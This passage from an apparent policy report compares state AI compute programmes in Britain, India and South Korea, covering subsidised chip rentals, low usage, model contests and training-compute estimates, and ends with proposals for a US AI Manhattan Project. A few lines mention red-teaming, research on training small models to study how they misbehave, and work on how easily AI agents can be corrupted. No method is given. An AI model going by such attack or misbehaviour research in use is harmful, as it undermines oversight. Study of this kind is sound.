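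Both programmes were still plans when DSIT published the roadmap three months later. The roadmap gives no separate budget or opening date for either. Under its plan, new National Supercomputing Centres, starting with Edinburgh, would connect the supercomputers to both programmes and provide trusted research environments, the British term for secure processing environments.

Smaller projects are building datasets from scratch. The government put £8 million into OpenBind, which aims to create the world's largest open dataset on how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. Sovereign AI has also run a first funding round for new AI datasets and automated laboratories. Building new datasets avoids much of the legal difficulty of using patient records, but each dataset serves only one field.

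### Computing time for safety research

The AI Security Institute is the government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses. The roadmap guarantees it dedicated access to the AI Research Resource and lets it decide how to use its computing hours, so its staff don't have to compete with materials scientists or start-ups for time. The uses DSIT lists include evaluation, red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its flaws) and research on the risks of frontier models.

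The guarantee doesn't specify hours or a share of the machines, so its value is hard to judge. A tenth of Isambard-AI would give the institute about 545 chips all year, which would be plenty for testing open models and training small ones to study how they misbehave. A hundredth would be about 54 chips, which a well-funded university group might already have.

Safety researchers outside the institute have no reserved share of computing time. The evaluation contract on Contracts Finder (2025) lists "safer AI" among the programme's original policy objectives, but the main open call doesn't include safety in its six priorities. A safety team would have to present its work as AI for scientific discovery or fit it into another field. Some safety researchers do get time. Bristol mentions a project on how to train AI agents securely and how easily others can corrupt them, and Sovereign AI includes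 "trust and assurance" among the areas it supports.

The government could direct more computing to safety without buying more chips, by adding safety to the priorities for the next call. The Open Access terms also let UKRI and the department pause a project already under way to make room for high-priority work or an urgent national need. If a dangerous open model appeared, the institute could in principle take over a large part of Isambard-AI to study it.

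For a closed commercial model, the institute's main constraint is access. The developer keeps the model's parameters on its own servers, and free computing time in Bristol gives the institute no right to inspect them.

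## India: subsidising the price of rented chips

Private companies own nearly all the chips in India's national programme, the IndiaAI Mission. Users rent the chips at a price that the government sets by tender and partly pays. The cabinet approved the programme in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7 billion ($1.2 billion) over five years. The largest share, ₹45.6 billion, is for computing.

### How the tender sets a price

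The electronics and IT ministry invites cloud companies to bid a rental price for each type of chip. The lowest bid becomes the price, and companies that join later must match or undercut it, according to a ministerial answer to the upper house of Parliament, *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (Rajya Sabha, 2025). Companies stay on the approved list for 36 months, which can be extended by 12, according to the ministry's digital services division (NeGD, 2025).

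In March 2026 an H100 cost ₹153 ($1.76) an hour before subsidy, and Nvidia's newer B200 cost ₹323, according to IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users*. The state pays up to 40% of an eligible user's bill, which brings the H100 down to ₹92 ($1.06). Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025) reports the same subsidised price and explains that ₹65, the figure in most announcements, is an average across all the chips. That average includes cheaper chips, so a team training a large model pays more than ₹65.

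The tender saves users more than the subsidy does. If an H100 costs $3 an hour on the open market, the tender takes off $1.24 and the subsidy another 70 cents. But the tender doesn't always produce a low price. One older Nvidia chip, the A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, works out at ₹397 an hour when rented in eights, while the version with twice the memory costs ₹136. Presumably few companies bid to supply the 40-gigabyte version.

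To rent chips, an applicant registers on the mission's compute portal with a digital ID, then submits a project proposal and an estimated bill. According to IndiaAI, the portal automatically approves requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to run an eight-GPU server for 26 days. Larger requests, and any request for a subsidy, go to a committee. It considers the project's clarity, national importance and social benefit, as well as the team's experience, according to the Centre for Society and Policy (2026) at the Indian Institute of Science. Applicants hear by about the tenth of the following month and have 30 days to start.

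### Who pays for an idle chip

Britain bought its machines first and then gave users free time on them, so applicants had little reason to limit their requests. Indian users pay at least 60% of the rental price, which should make them more careful. If nobody rents a chip, the government pays nothing and the provider bears the loss.

This arrangement lets the government announce a large national stock of chips at very little cost. It also gives providers a reason to delay installing chips until they have customers. Cloud companies need their chips to be almost fully booked to recover the cost within three years, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. By October 2026 too few Indian users had come forward, and the government had agreed to let providers sell time at commercial rates to customers worldwide, according to Business Standard's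 *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

The government plans to buy five years of computing time in advance on the next 10,000 chips and hand it out as people apply. Like the European Union's advance purchases, this moves much of the risk to the public. The chips would supply 438 million GPU-hours if they ran continuously. An official gave Business Standard two example prices, ₹57 an hour for an Intel chip and ₹168 an hour for an AMD one. At those prices, the full amount would cost between ₹25 billion and ₹74 billion, compared with ₹45.6 billion for the mission's whole computing budget.

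A long contract should cost less per hour. The tender results in the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) list one AMD chip at ₹169 an hour on demand and ₹86 on a one-year contract. But the government would need far more users than it has now to avoid paying for idle chips under such a contract.

India is also starting to build some public capacity. The government has ordered a 1.1-exaFLOPS AI system, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). It is also setting up a secure cluster of 3,000 GPUs for strategic uses, according to *India AI Stack* (2026) from PIB, the government's press office.

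### Offered, installed, allocated and in use

Announcements usually give the number of GPUs "onboarded", meaning that approved companies have offered them. The available figures for later stages are much lower and come from different dates.

| Stage | GPUs | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Offered by providers | 38,231 | March 2026 |
| Offered by providers | Over 45,000 | June 2026 |
| Installed | About 17,300 | June 2025 |
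| Allocated, according to the portal | 22,754 | November 2025 |
| Assigned to users, according to an IndiaAI letter | 12,638 | Reported by August 2026 |
| In use, according to the same letter | 7,418 | Reported by August 2026 |

The March figure comes from a minister's reply to Parliament, reported by IANS (2026), and the June figure from Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. The government had approved 34,333 chips when providers had installed about 17,300, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

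IndiaAI sent the letter to the cloud providers, and the Economic Times reported its contents. According to veda.ng's account of the story, providers had committed 33,099 GPUs, so users were running 22% of them. The portal's higher allocation figure may include projects that had finished or never started. Financial Express cites an October 2026 report by the research firm Rhodium Group that found nearly 80% of the GPUs unused, but this is so close to the letter's figure that it may come from the same data.

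In July 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told Parliament that the mission had supported 237 projects and approved 9.3 million GPU-hours, equal to about 1,060 chips running for a year, according to *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). That can't be the whole programme, because Sarvam AI alone received 4,096 chips for six months, or 17.9 million GPU-hours. The subsidy total on the portal is ₹13.3 billion, according to IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, which would cover 87 million hours even if the state paid the full hourly price of an H100. The minister's figure probably leaves out the teams building large models.

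Actual spending has been much lower. IndiaAI had received ₹4.0 billion by 9 February 2026, or 3.9% of its five-year budget, according to veda.ng's account of the government's answer to Rajya Sabha question 1668. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When India’s AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality* (2026) puts spending at about ₹11 billion, with more than 85% going to compute subsidies, but its figure may include money the government had only budgeted or promised. The government cut IndiaAI's allocation for the year to March 2026 from ₹20 billion to ₹8 billion, and set aside ₹10 billion for the following year. A parliamentary committee criticised slow spending and funding gaps across the ministry's main programmes, including IndiaAI, according to ThePrint.

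Low spending and low usage together show that Indian AI development has not used the full capacity of the 45,000 chips on offer. Low spending alone doesn't prove that the subsidy has failed, since the state saves money when chips are idle.

### Why users stay away

*Democratising Compute in India* (2026), a paper from the Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bangalore, argues that the subsidy removes a financial barrier but adds an administrative one. A start-up that needs chips this week may choose a commercial cloud rather than wait for a committee that meets monthly.

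The scheme also doesn't match what many companies want, much as idle Chinese data centres often had the wrong chips for their customers. *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) quotes Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, as saying that more than 60% of start-ups asking for access want GPUs for inference, which means running finished models. But S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior official, said in November 2026 that support so far had covered training, and that the government was working out how to support inference (NDTV, *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam AI*). Kate also says that a seven-day limit on leases is risky for teams adapting models, because a training job may need longer.

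Rhodium Group points to weak demand for Indian data centres in general. Large Indian IT firms serve customers in many countries, so they prefer global clouds. Few Indian AI start-ups train models, and most build applications on established cloud platforms. India's AI start-ups raised only $1.3 billion in 2025. Subsidised GPUs help a company only if it can pay the 60% of the bill that the subsidy doesn't cover and hire engineers to use the chips.

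### Sarvam's 4,096 chips

The mission gives larger allocations to teams building foundation models, which are general models that others can adapt. India has kept adding teams, whereas South Korea makes its teams compete for chips. India chose Sarvam in April 2025, had selected 12 teams by February 2026 and had identified 20 proposals by July.

Accounts of the subsidy for these teams conflict. Outlook Business reports that the state pays their whole computing bill, but its figures for Sarvam show a subsidy of ₹987 million on a bill of ₹2.47 billion, or 40%. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar also describes a 40% discount, according to Asianet Newsable's *Govt Finds No Misuse of IndiaAI Mission Support Given to Sarvam AI*. PIB puts the support at up to 25% of costs, through a mix of grants and equity. The best-supported figure for Sarvam is 40%, though other teams may have different terms.

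The government may also get shares in return. According to press reports relayed by veda.ng, Sarvam's subsidy takes the form of debentures, a kind of loan, that must convert into shares and could give the state 1% to 2% of the company. At those percentages, the subsidy would value Sarvam at about $570 million to $1.1 billion. Unlike an ordinary discount, the shares would let the public gain if the company did well.

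Sarvam's chips came from the Indian cloud company Yotta. If it had used all of them for a single training run at 40% of peak speed, the formula in the first section gives

4,096 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 15.8 million seconds = 2.6×10^25 FLOP

The main result of India's chip subsidy is Sarvam 105B, a 105-billion-parameter model that Sarvam trained from scratch on the subsidised chips. If Sarvam had used all its time on those chips for a single training run, the run would have used slightly more computing power than the estimate for GPT-4 and about a fortieth as much as the largest runs of 2026. The actual run must have been smaller, because Sarvam also released a 30-billion-parameter model and would have needed time for experiments.

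Better training methods could make Sarvam 105B stronger than GPT-4 for the same amount of computing, but the leading developers have those methods too, and far more chips. The model is therefore very unlikely to match GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 in general ability, though it could compete on particular Indian languages. Officials usually cite its parameter count, which is a poor guide to its performance in either area. Krishnan says Sarvam's frontier model "will come in due course".

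Sarvam is now working on a trillion-parameter model, again with government support, but it will not be a frontier model unless the company gets much more computing power. The subsidised chips are of many types and belong to 15 providers. Even if the providers could put 45,000 H100s in one cluster, a 100-day run would reach 1.6×10^26 FLOP, about a sixth of the largest runs of 2026.

### AIKosh

The mission's data platform, AIKosh, brings together datasets and models from public and private organisations. It holds non-personal data such as census tables, satellite images and recordings in Indian languages. Some datasets are open to anyone, others require registration, and the more sensitive ones require permission. The platform also rates datasets, according to Inc42's *Govt Launches Compute Portal & AIKosha To Supercharge India’s AI Ambitions*.

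AIKosh grew from 367 datasets in May 2025 to more than 14,000 datasets and 331 models in July 2026. Usage has been modest. By December 2025 it had 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads, according to PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026). The platform had 5,722 datasets that month, so the average was fewer than five downloads per dataset. The figures don't show how many users trained a model on what they downloaded. AIKosh's clearest link to the mission's model builders is as a place where the government makes their finished models available, rather than as a source of training data.

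The mission allots less than 2% of its budget to datasets and 44% to computing. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that the world market will make computing cheaper anyway, while nobody else will collect data in India's many languages. He is right that language data needs public money more than computing does. A government campaign asking people to donate voice samples had gathered fewer than 80,000 usable ones by late 2025, according to the Centre for Society and Policy. But computing may not get cheaper in the short run, as China's price rises in 2026 showed, and a team that can't afford to train on a language dataset has little use for it.

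### What cheaper chips can speed up

The subsidy is most useful to teams that need dozens or hundreds of GPUs for a few weeks. They can adapt an open model to Indian court documents, train a speech system for several languages, or run university experiments. Gnani AI, for example, is building a voice model with 14 billion parameters.

Some of this work takes little computing. The start-up Soket AI trained EKA-1, one of the newest models, on 7.5 trillion tokens. The model has 26 billion parameters and supports more than 100 Indian and international languages and programming languages. If it uses all its parameters for every token, training took about 1.2×10^24 FLOP, which Sarvam's 4,096 chips could have done in just over eight days. Organisations can run it on their own computers without an internet connection, which matters to hospitals or ministries that can't send data to a foreign cloud.

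Spreading chips among hundreds of projects won't produce a frontier model. Hari Balaji, a consultant at EY India quoted by Singh, wants the government to concentrate its subsidised GPUs on a few strong teams. That would allow bigger training runs, but even the whole pool is too small to match the leaders. For now, most of the chips are idle, so India can support a large team without turning smaller ones away.

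### What the state asks in return

Users must prove their identity, describe their project and follow security rules, and IndiaAI can audit their use. The committee publishes the approved projects and their subsidies each month. According to the Takshashila Institution, users have no general duty to share the resulting models or datasets, although Sarvam and Soket won support with proposals for open-source models.

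Safety is a small part of the scheme. The committee's four criteria don't include a plan to test a model for dangerous abilities, although an allocation the size of Sarvam's could be enough to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which European law presumes systemic risk. The mission has budgeted ₹205 million, about 0.2% of its total, for safe and trusted AI, including research on subjects such as bias and making models forget data.

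The committee could make safety tests a condition of the subsidy, but developers could avoid them by renting chips elsewhere, as in Europe. A 1% or 2% stake also wouldn't give the government enough votes to stop a training run.

A dispute in November 2026 tested the rules on how companies use government support. After Sarvam began selling access to Chinese open models, critics asked whether a company with state backing for an Indian model should do so. Kumar replied that the service ran on GPUs the company had obtained without government help. Krishnan said the ministry had found no misuse, but he based that partly on what Sarvam had told it.

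## South Korea: giving chips and data to competing teams

Unlike India, South Korea has been reducing the number of model builders it supports. Its Independent AI Foundation Model project, launched in June 2025, gives each team free use of chips and access to shared data, and tests the teams' models about every six months. Teams that fail lose support, which lets the science ministry give more to the rest. The ministry plans to choose two finalists in February 2027.

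The goal was a Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). Teams also had to train their models from scratch so that Korean organisations could run and modify them without depending on a foreign developer.

### What the teams receive

Fifteen consortia applied, and in August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the games-company affiliate NC AI and the start-up Upstage, according to *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026). SK Telecom and Naver had their own chips, so for the first round the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100s from them for the other three teams to use. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but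 only Upstage accepted.

Kan and colleagues put the project's total budget at about $350 million, which is less than the lowest estimate of the cost of GPT-6 Astra's training run.

About $45 million went on data. Most of it paid Korean companies for books, news articles and video broadcasts, which all the teams could use along with some government records. Each team also got about $2 million to buy data for itself. A single purchase of the shared material saved five teams from negotiating separately with the same publishers.

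The payments dealt with copyright by contract, at least for the shared material. Privacy is harder to assess, because paying a newspaper doesn't settle the rights of the people named in its articles, and Kan and colleagues describe no separate safeguards for personal details in the government records. The project requires teams to release their models openly, so anyone can try to extract passages or personal details that a model has memorised.

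### Naver and the borrowed encoders

The ministry announced the first results on 15 January 2026. Benchmarks (standard tests of a model's abilities) counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user assessments for 25. LG scored highest in all three, with 33.6, 31.6 and 25 points, according to KBS World's *Chính phủ Hàn Quốc công bố ba nhóm tiếp tục phát triển*.

Officials had planned to drop one team but dropped two, NC AI and Naver. NC AI had the lowest score. Naver had scored well enough to continue, but its model used vision and audio encoders from Qwen, a family of models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. An encoder is a smaller neural network that turns an image or a sound into numbers the language model can process.

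Accounts of Naver's offence differ. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* reports that the ministry said Naver had fine-tuned existing foreign models. Kan and colleagues describe a narrower offence, attaching a borrowed component to a language model. They also say the rules on open-source parts were unclear until after the teams had submitted their models, when the government decided that teams could copy a foreign design but had to train every component themselves. Naver said it already had its own encoders and could swap them in at any time.

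The rule makes sense if the aim is independence, because a Korean model that needs a Chinese component could run into trouble over licences or updates. But settling the details after the deadline was unfair. The ministry could easily have set a clear rule in August 2025, which would probably have kept one of the country's strongest developers in the contest.

The ministry then opened a revival round to fill the empty place. Naver, NC AI and Kakao, which had missed the original shortlist, declined to enter, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026). An industry insider told the newspaper that many companies saw little to gain relative to the risk. Public elimination can make a company look technically weak, which matters a lot to a cloud provider selling AI to businesses. Only two start-ups applied, and Motif Technologies won.

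### How the highest-scoring model lost

Motif had fewer than 30 employees and had raised only $17 million. Its Motif 3 model later scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. This was the best result for any model from outside the United States and China. Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. On 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif and kept the other three.

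The scoring explains how this could happen. The index supplied 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and a Korean government agency's test supplied the other 15, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*. If officials simply took a quarter of each index score, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth

0.25 × (47 − 31) = 4 points

That matches the gap between the best and worst benchmark results reported in The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* (2026). User assessments differed by five points, so a large difference in measured ability counted for slightly less than users' preferences.

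The final margin was small. SK Telecom scored 70.6 in total and Upstage 69.9, according to *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (이, 2026). The category averages add up to 68.9, so Motif must have scored between about 65 and 68, no more than five points behind LG, which came third.

The ministry said Motif had done less well on usability and practical application. This is a legitimate concern for a programme meant to spread AI through industry. SK Telecom already runs large commercial services, while a 30-person start-up has few customers. But the judgement is open to doubt, because users knew whose model they were testing and the experts marked criteria such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact", which tend to favour large companies. The results are also disputed. Kan and colleagues say Motif came last with both experts and users, but Han and Kim (2026), who obtained detailed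 scores for the news site Edaily, report that it was competitive in the expert review.

Developers can also inflate benchmark scores by training for the tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to check for this, and the company found no evidence of systematic memorisation. Motif filed an objection and asked for its detailed scores, but the third round has gone ahead without it.

Motif is also the best evidence that public chips changed what a team could build. It had 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips, the same number the ministry reports providing in the first half of 2026. Five months on those chips would allow about 10^25 FLOP, a hundredth of the computation in the largest training runs of 2026. Kan and colleagues estimate the total computing cost, including experiments, at about $15 million, which is nearly all the money Motif had ever raised. Motif could hardly have spent that much on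 one model, so without the project Motif 3 would probably not exist in this form.

### Falling short of 95%

The ministry said in August that the Korean models had narrowed the gap with the world's best, but by December they were far behind on a newer and harder version of the index. According to ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*, Upstage's Solar Pro 4 scored 14, SK Telecom's contest model 9 and an LG model 8, against 66 for Claude Fable 5.2. An index score isn't a percentage of ability, but no reasonable reading of these scores comes near 95%. Motif 3 has no score on the new version, and its 47 on the earlier version isn't comparable.

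LG has since released K-EXAONE 2.5, which it trained further after the second round. In LG's own tests, the model scored 74.6 on an office automation benchmark, about level with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026). The previous version had scored 16.9. However, Flash is DeepSeek's lightweight model, and LG cut the number of supported languages from ten to two. LG is aiming for frontier-level performance by January 2027, but the December scores make that look very unlikely.

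The government is also creating demand for Korean models. Each of the three operators of "AI for Everyone", a public chatbot service due to open on 15 December, must use its own Korean models for at least half of all usage and other Korean companies' models for at least another 30%. This gives developers users and feedback, but the public could end up with a worse assistant than those already available elsewhere.

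### Buying the chips

The state began its own purchases with 1.46 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) for 13,000 GPUs, which Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao installed in their data centres. About 10,500 are for government programmes and the companies keep the rest for their own use, according to *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database. The largest government cluster has 510 servers, or 4,080 B200 GPUs, so the public chips can't all work on one training run.

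In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply South Korea with 260,000 GPUs. Up to 50,000 are for the government, 60,000 for Naver, and 50,000 each for Samsung, SK and Hyundai, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea to officially launch 'two-track' strategy to develop text-based, physical AI models*. Companies will control about four-fifths of the total, and the contest gives the ministry no say over how they use those GPUs.

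In June 2026 the ministry selected Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group for a second purchase of 10,000 newer chips, worth about 2 trillion won (최, 2026, *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*). By 13 November the state had secured about 21,000 of the 35,000 GPUs it plans to buy directly, counted in B200 equivalents. The other 14,000 should arrive by early 2027, and a separate national computing centre will provide 15,000 more (양, 2026, *정부 "젠슨 황 사임에도 엔비디아 GPU 26만장 공급 예정대로"*).

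The table again counts a B200 as two and a half H100s and assumes that each group of chips could work on one run for 100 days at 40% of peak speed.

| Chips | Training compute | Share of a 10^27 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| 256 H200s, the limit for an ordinary project | 9×10^23 FLOP | 0.09% |
| 128 B200s, the alternative limit | 1.1×10^24 FLOP | 0.1% |
| 1,000 B200s, for one team in round three | 8.6×10^24 FLOP | 0.9% |
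| 6,000 B200s, set aside for the contest | 5.2×10^25 FLOP | 5% |
| 21,000 B200-equivalents, secured by November 2026 | 1.8×10^26 FLOP | 18% |
| 50,000 B200-equivalents, the state's planned total | 4.3×10^26 FLOP | 43% |

Even all 50,000 chips in a single cluster would be too few to match the largest training runs of 2026, and by the time they arrive, the leading developers will be training at a larger scale. The ministry values the third-round chips at 40 billion won per team for six months, or about $7 per GPU-hour. That is nearly twice the pre-subsidy price of a B200 in India's tender.

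### Chips for everyone else

Most users of the public chips are outside the contest. Their fees fall between Britain's free computing time and India's partly subsidised rents. Universities and research institutes pay nothing, while small companies and start-ups pay 5% to 10% of the market price, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Support 4,000 Government-Secured GPUs*. Companies run by young people pay half that rate.

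The scheme opened in December 2025 with 2,296 H200s and 2,040 B200s. A project can receive 16 to 256 H200s or 16 to 128 B200s for up to a year. Experts judge each project on its likely technical and social impact, its contribution to Korean AI and whether the team is ready to use the chips. Companies outside the capital region get extra points, and applicants for the larger allocations face an interview. If every winner had asked for the maximum, the opening stock would have served about 25 projects.

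By September 2026 the government had allocated 10,104 chips to 215 projects, including the national ones, but only 51.8% of the chips were in use, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*. ServerNews' *Южная Корея раздала более 10 000 ИИ-ускорителей* reports that large companies were using 80.6% of their chips, start-ups 46.1% and universities 42.1%, and that at least 15 projects were using less than a fifth of theirs.

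The ministry had promised in its programme description to reassign idle chips, and the rules allow it, but officials had not taken any back. A university that pays nothing has no financial reason to return a chip, and it may fear that it won't get another. Other small teams complain that they can't get enough computing power. The ministry replies that research needs chips at irregular times. That is true, but it is a reason for shorter loans or a shared queue rather than for leaving half the stock idle.

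A lack of skilled staff may be a bigger obstacle than money. 남 and 한 (2026) note in *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백* that running many GPUs efficiently takes specialists in distributed training and scheduling, whom small companies and university laboratories struggle to hire. In a 2023 survey of 2,354 Korean AI companies, staff shortages ranked as a worse problem than computing shortages.

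Small, short-term allocations can also limit research and waste time. South Korea's weather agency needed 192 GPUs to train a national weather and climate model but received 128, so it has had to lower the resolution of its data and train on less of it. Like other users, it must reapply every six months or year, and even if it succeeds, it needs two to three months to move its data and rebuild its systems, according to Segye Ilbo's *기상청 AI, GPU 10장 중 8장 ‘남의 것’*. A project on a one-year grant could lose a sixth to a quarter of its time.

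### One team or several

In October 2026 the ministry concluded that the contest could not produce a frontier model. Second vice minister Ryu Je-myung said that companies and experts agreed on the need to concentrate resources, and that handing out 1,000 GPUs at a time would not be enough, according to 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*. He is right that 1,000 GPUs are too few. Giving one team all of the roughly 3,000 B200s that the three remaining teams have between them would triple its largest possible run, but only to about 2.6×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, a fortieth of the largest runs of 2026.

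The ministry has therefore planned a separate frontier programme with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment, which private investors must match. The programme would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, for about 3.85 trillion won. If each chip is four times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, together they could perform 1.4×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, or several times that at lower precision. Ryu calls it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies and wants a model close to the best Chinese ones, which is a more believable goal.

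Another 800 billion won would pay for about a trillion tokens of high-quality data, according to *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026). The price is roughly $600 per million tokens, and the total is less than 1% of the text in the frontier run estimated earlier. At that price, the ministry must mean specialist material, such as expert problems and answers, rather than ordinary text.

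A serious weakness of concentration is that officials have to pick the right team. In August 2025 they would have been unlikely to pick Motif, which wasn't among the original five. A contest with several entrants gave this unknown company a chance to show what it could do. The judges then dropped it, so the country paid to discover a strong team and stopped supporting it six months later.

Contests also duplicate work, because every team trains its own large model from scratch. Sharing data avoided some of this. According to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the two programmes to avoid paying for the same datasets twice. A sensible compromise would be to run small contests early, when a few million dollars is enough to show which teams are good, and give most of the chips to one or two of them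 soon afterwards. South Korea has gone some way towards this but has kept changing what the winners receive. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament that officials first meant to give the frontier work to the two finalists, then opened it to other companies for fear of favouritism.

The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model* (2026) reports that the frontier tender could produce a winner as early as February 2027, with work starting in March. The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026) reports that the budget parliament passed on 2 December includes 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data and training specialists. It also reports that the finalists will get the first offer to take part, though it isn't clear how that fits with an open tender.

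### Putting safety into the tests

Every six months the ministry examines several new models and decides whether their developers keep their chips, which would be a natural point to test the models for dangerous abilities. But by August 2026 the government had not evaluated any of the contest models for safety before release, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). The Korea AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 models, but only after release. Its remit already includes the risk that a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, according to its *AI Safety Assessment*.

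The judging included safety. The ministry said experts had rated LG's second-round model highly for reliability and risk management. But when safety is one item in a points total, a team can make up for a poor safety result with better benchmark scores. A minimum safety standard that every team must pass would prevent this. The originality rule already works that way, and the ministry enforced it against Naver, so it is evidently willing to lose a strong team over a breach.

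The order of events would have to change. The second-round teams published their models in July, and the ministry announced its results in August. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it can lose future support if the model fails a safety test, but no one can withdraw the model. The institute would need each model several weeks before publication, and the ministry would have to let teams fix a problem and take the test again, which is hard to fit into a six-month round.

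The teams have enough chips to make such tests worthwhile. In six months, a team with 1,000 B200s could perform about 1.6×10^25 FLOP, above the level at which European law presumes systemic risk. But competition could work against safety, because a team that expects to lose its government support over a few points has a strong reason to move staff from safety research to benchmarks and to keep quiet about problems the judges haven't found. Rewarding teams for reporting problems early would help.

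In October the ministry was still discussing the third-round criteria with the three companies, so it could still add a safety standard before February. As in Europe and India, such a condition would bind only developers that want public support, and Naver and Motif are already out of the contest. The frontier programme could give the state more control, because the state will be an investor and could make pre-release testing a term of the investment agreement. By late October, Bae had not decided what form the company would take or how much of it the public would own.

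## A single American national project: how much faster?

South Korea's ministry concluded that it couldn't reach the frontier by dividing its chips among several teams. Some Americans want to concentrate resources on a far larger scale, in a government-backed project that would put most of the country's AI compute under one decision-maker. This idea is usually called an AI Manhattan Project. Because American companies own most of the world's AI chips, pooling their chips could allow training runs that no other country could attempt.

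### What the proposals ask for

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that some form of government project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading developers to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The arrangement would resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, or a joint venture with AI and cloud companies, rather than outright nationalisation. His main concerns were security and control, but he also wanted the project to "use every GPU we can find".

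The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defined as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive field. The commission asked Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to give AI supplies the top priority rating in defence procurement. Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission offered no specific investment strategy. Its plan would give private developers more money and first claim on supplies without asking them to merge, whereas Aschenbrenner expected them to pool their resources.

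By December 2026 the government had adopted neither version. Energy Secretary Chris Wright echoed the commission's call in July 2025, according to CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*. The Genesis Mission is not a substitute, because it has no mechanism for bringing in private companies' large-scale computing, as the Hamiltonian Journal points out. By 2025 the commission's priorities had changed. Its top recommendation that year was a new agency for export controls and sanctions, and its advice on AI was in a classified annex, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

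In June 2026 President Trump said he was open to partial government ownership of AI companies, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A stake in several companies wouldn't combine their chips. In a letter to Congress, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer proposed something narrower, a dedicated government supply of "strategic compute" that he compared to the national petroleum reserve (Lehane, 2026). Agencies would use it to run frontier models for national security, so it wouldn't replace private training.

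OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early 2026 that it might be better for a government project to build AGI, but that this didn't seem likely on the current trajectory, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

### Two routes to the same number

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate of what a national project could achieve. It estimates how large a training run the United States could carry out by the end of 2027 if it matched the effort it put into the atomic bomb or the Moon landing. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak, and NASA received 0.8% at the height of the Apollo programme, a share worth about $244 billion a year in 2025.

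They assumed three years of spending at that level, with 80% going on hardware. An H100 delivers about 2.2×10^10 FLOP/s per dollar, which implies a price of $45,000, and they expected chips to improve by 30% a year:

0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) × 2.2×10^10 = 1.7×10^22 FLOP/s

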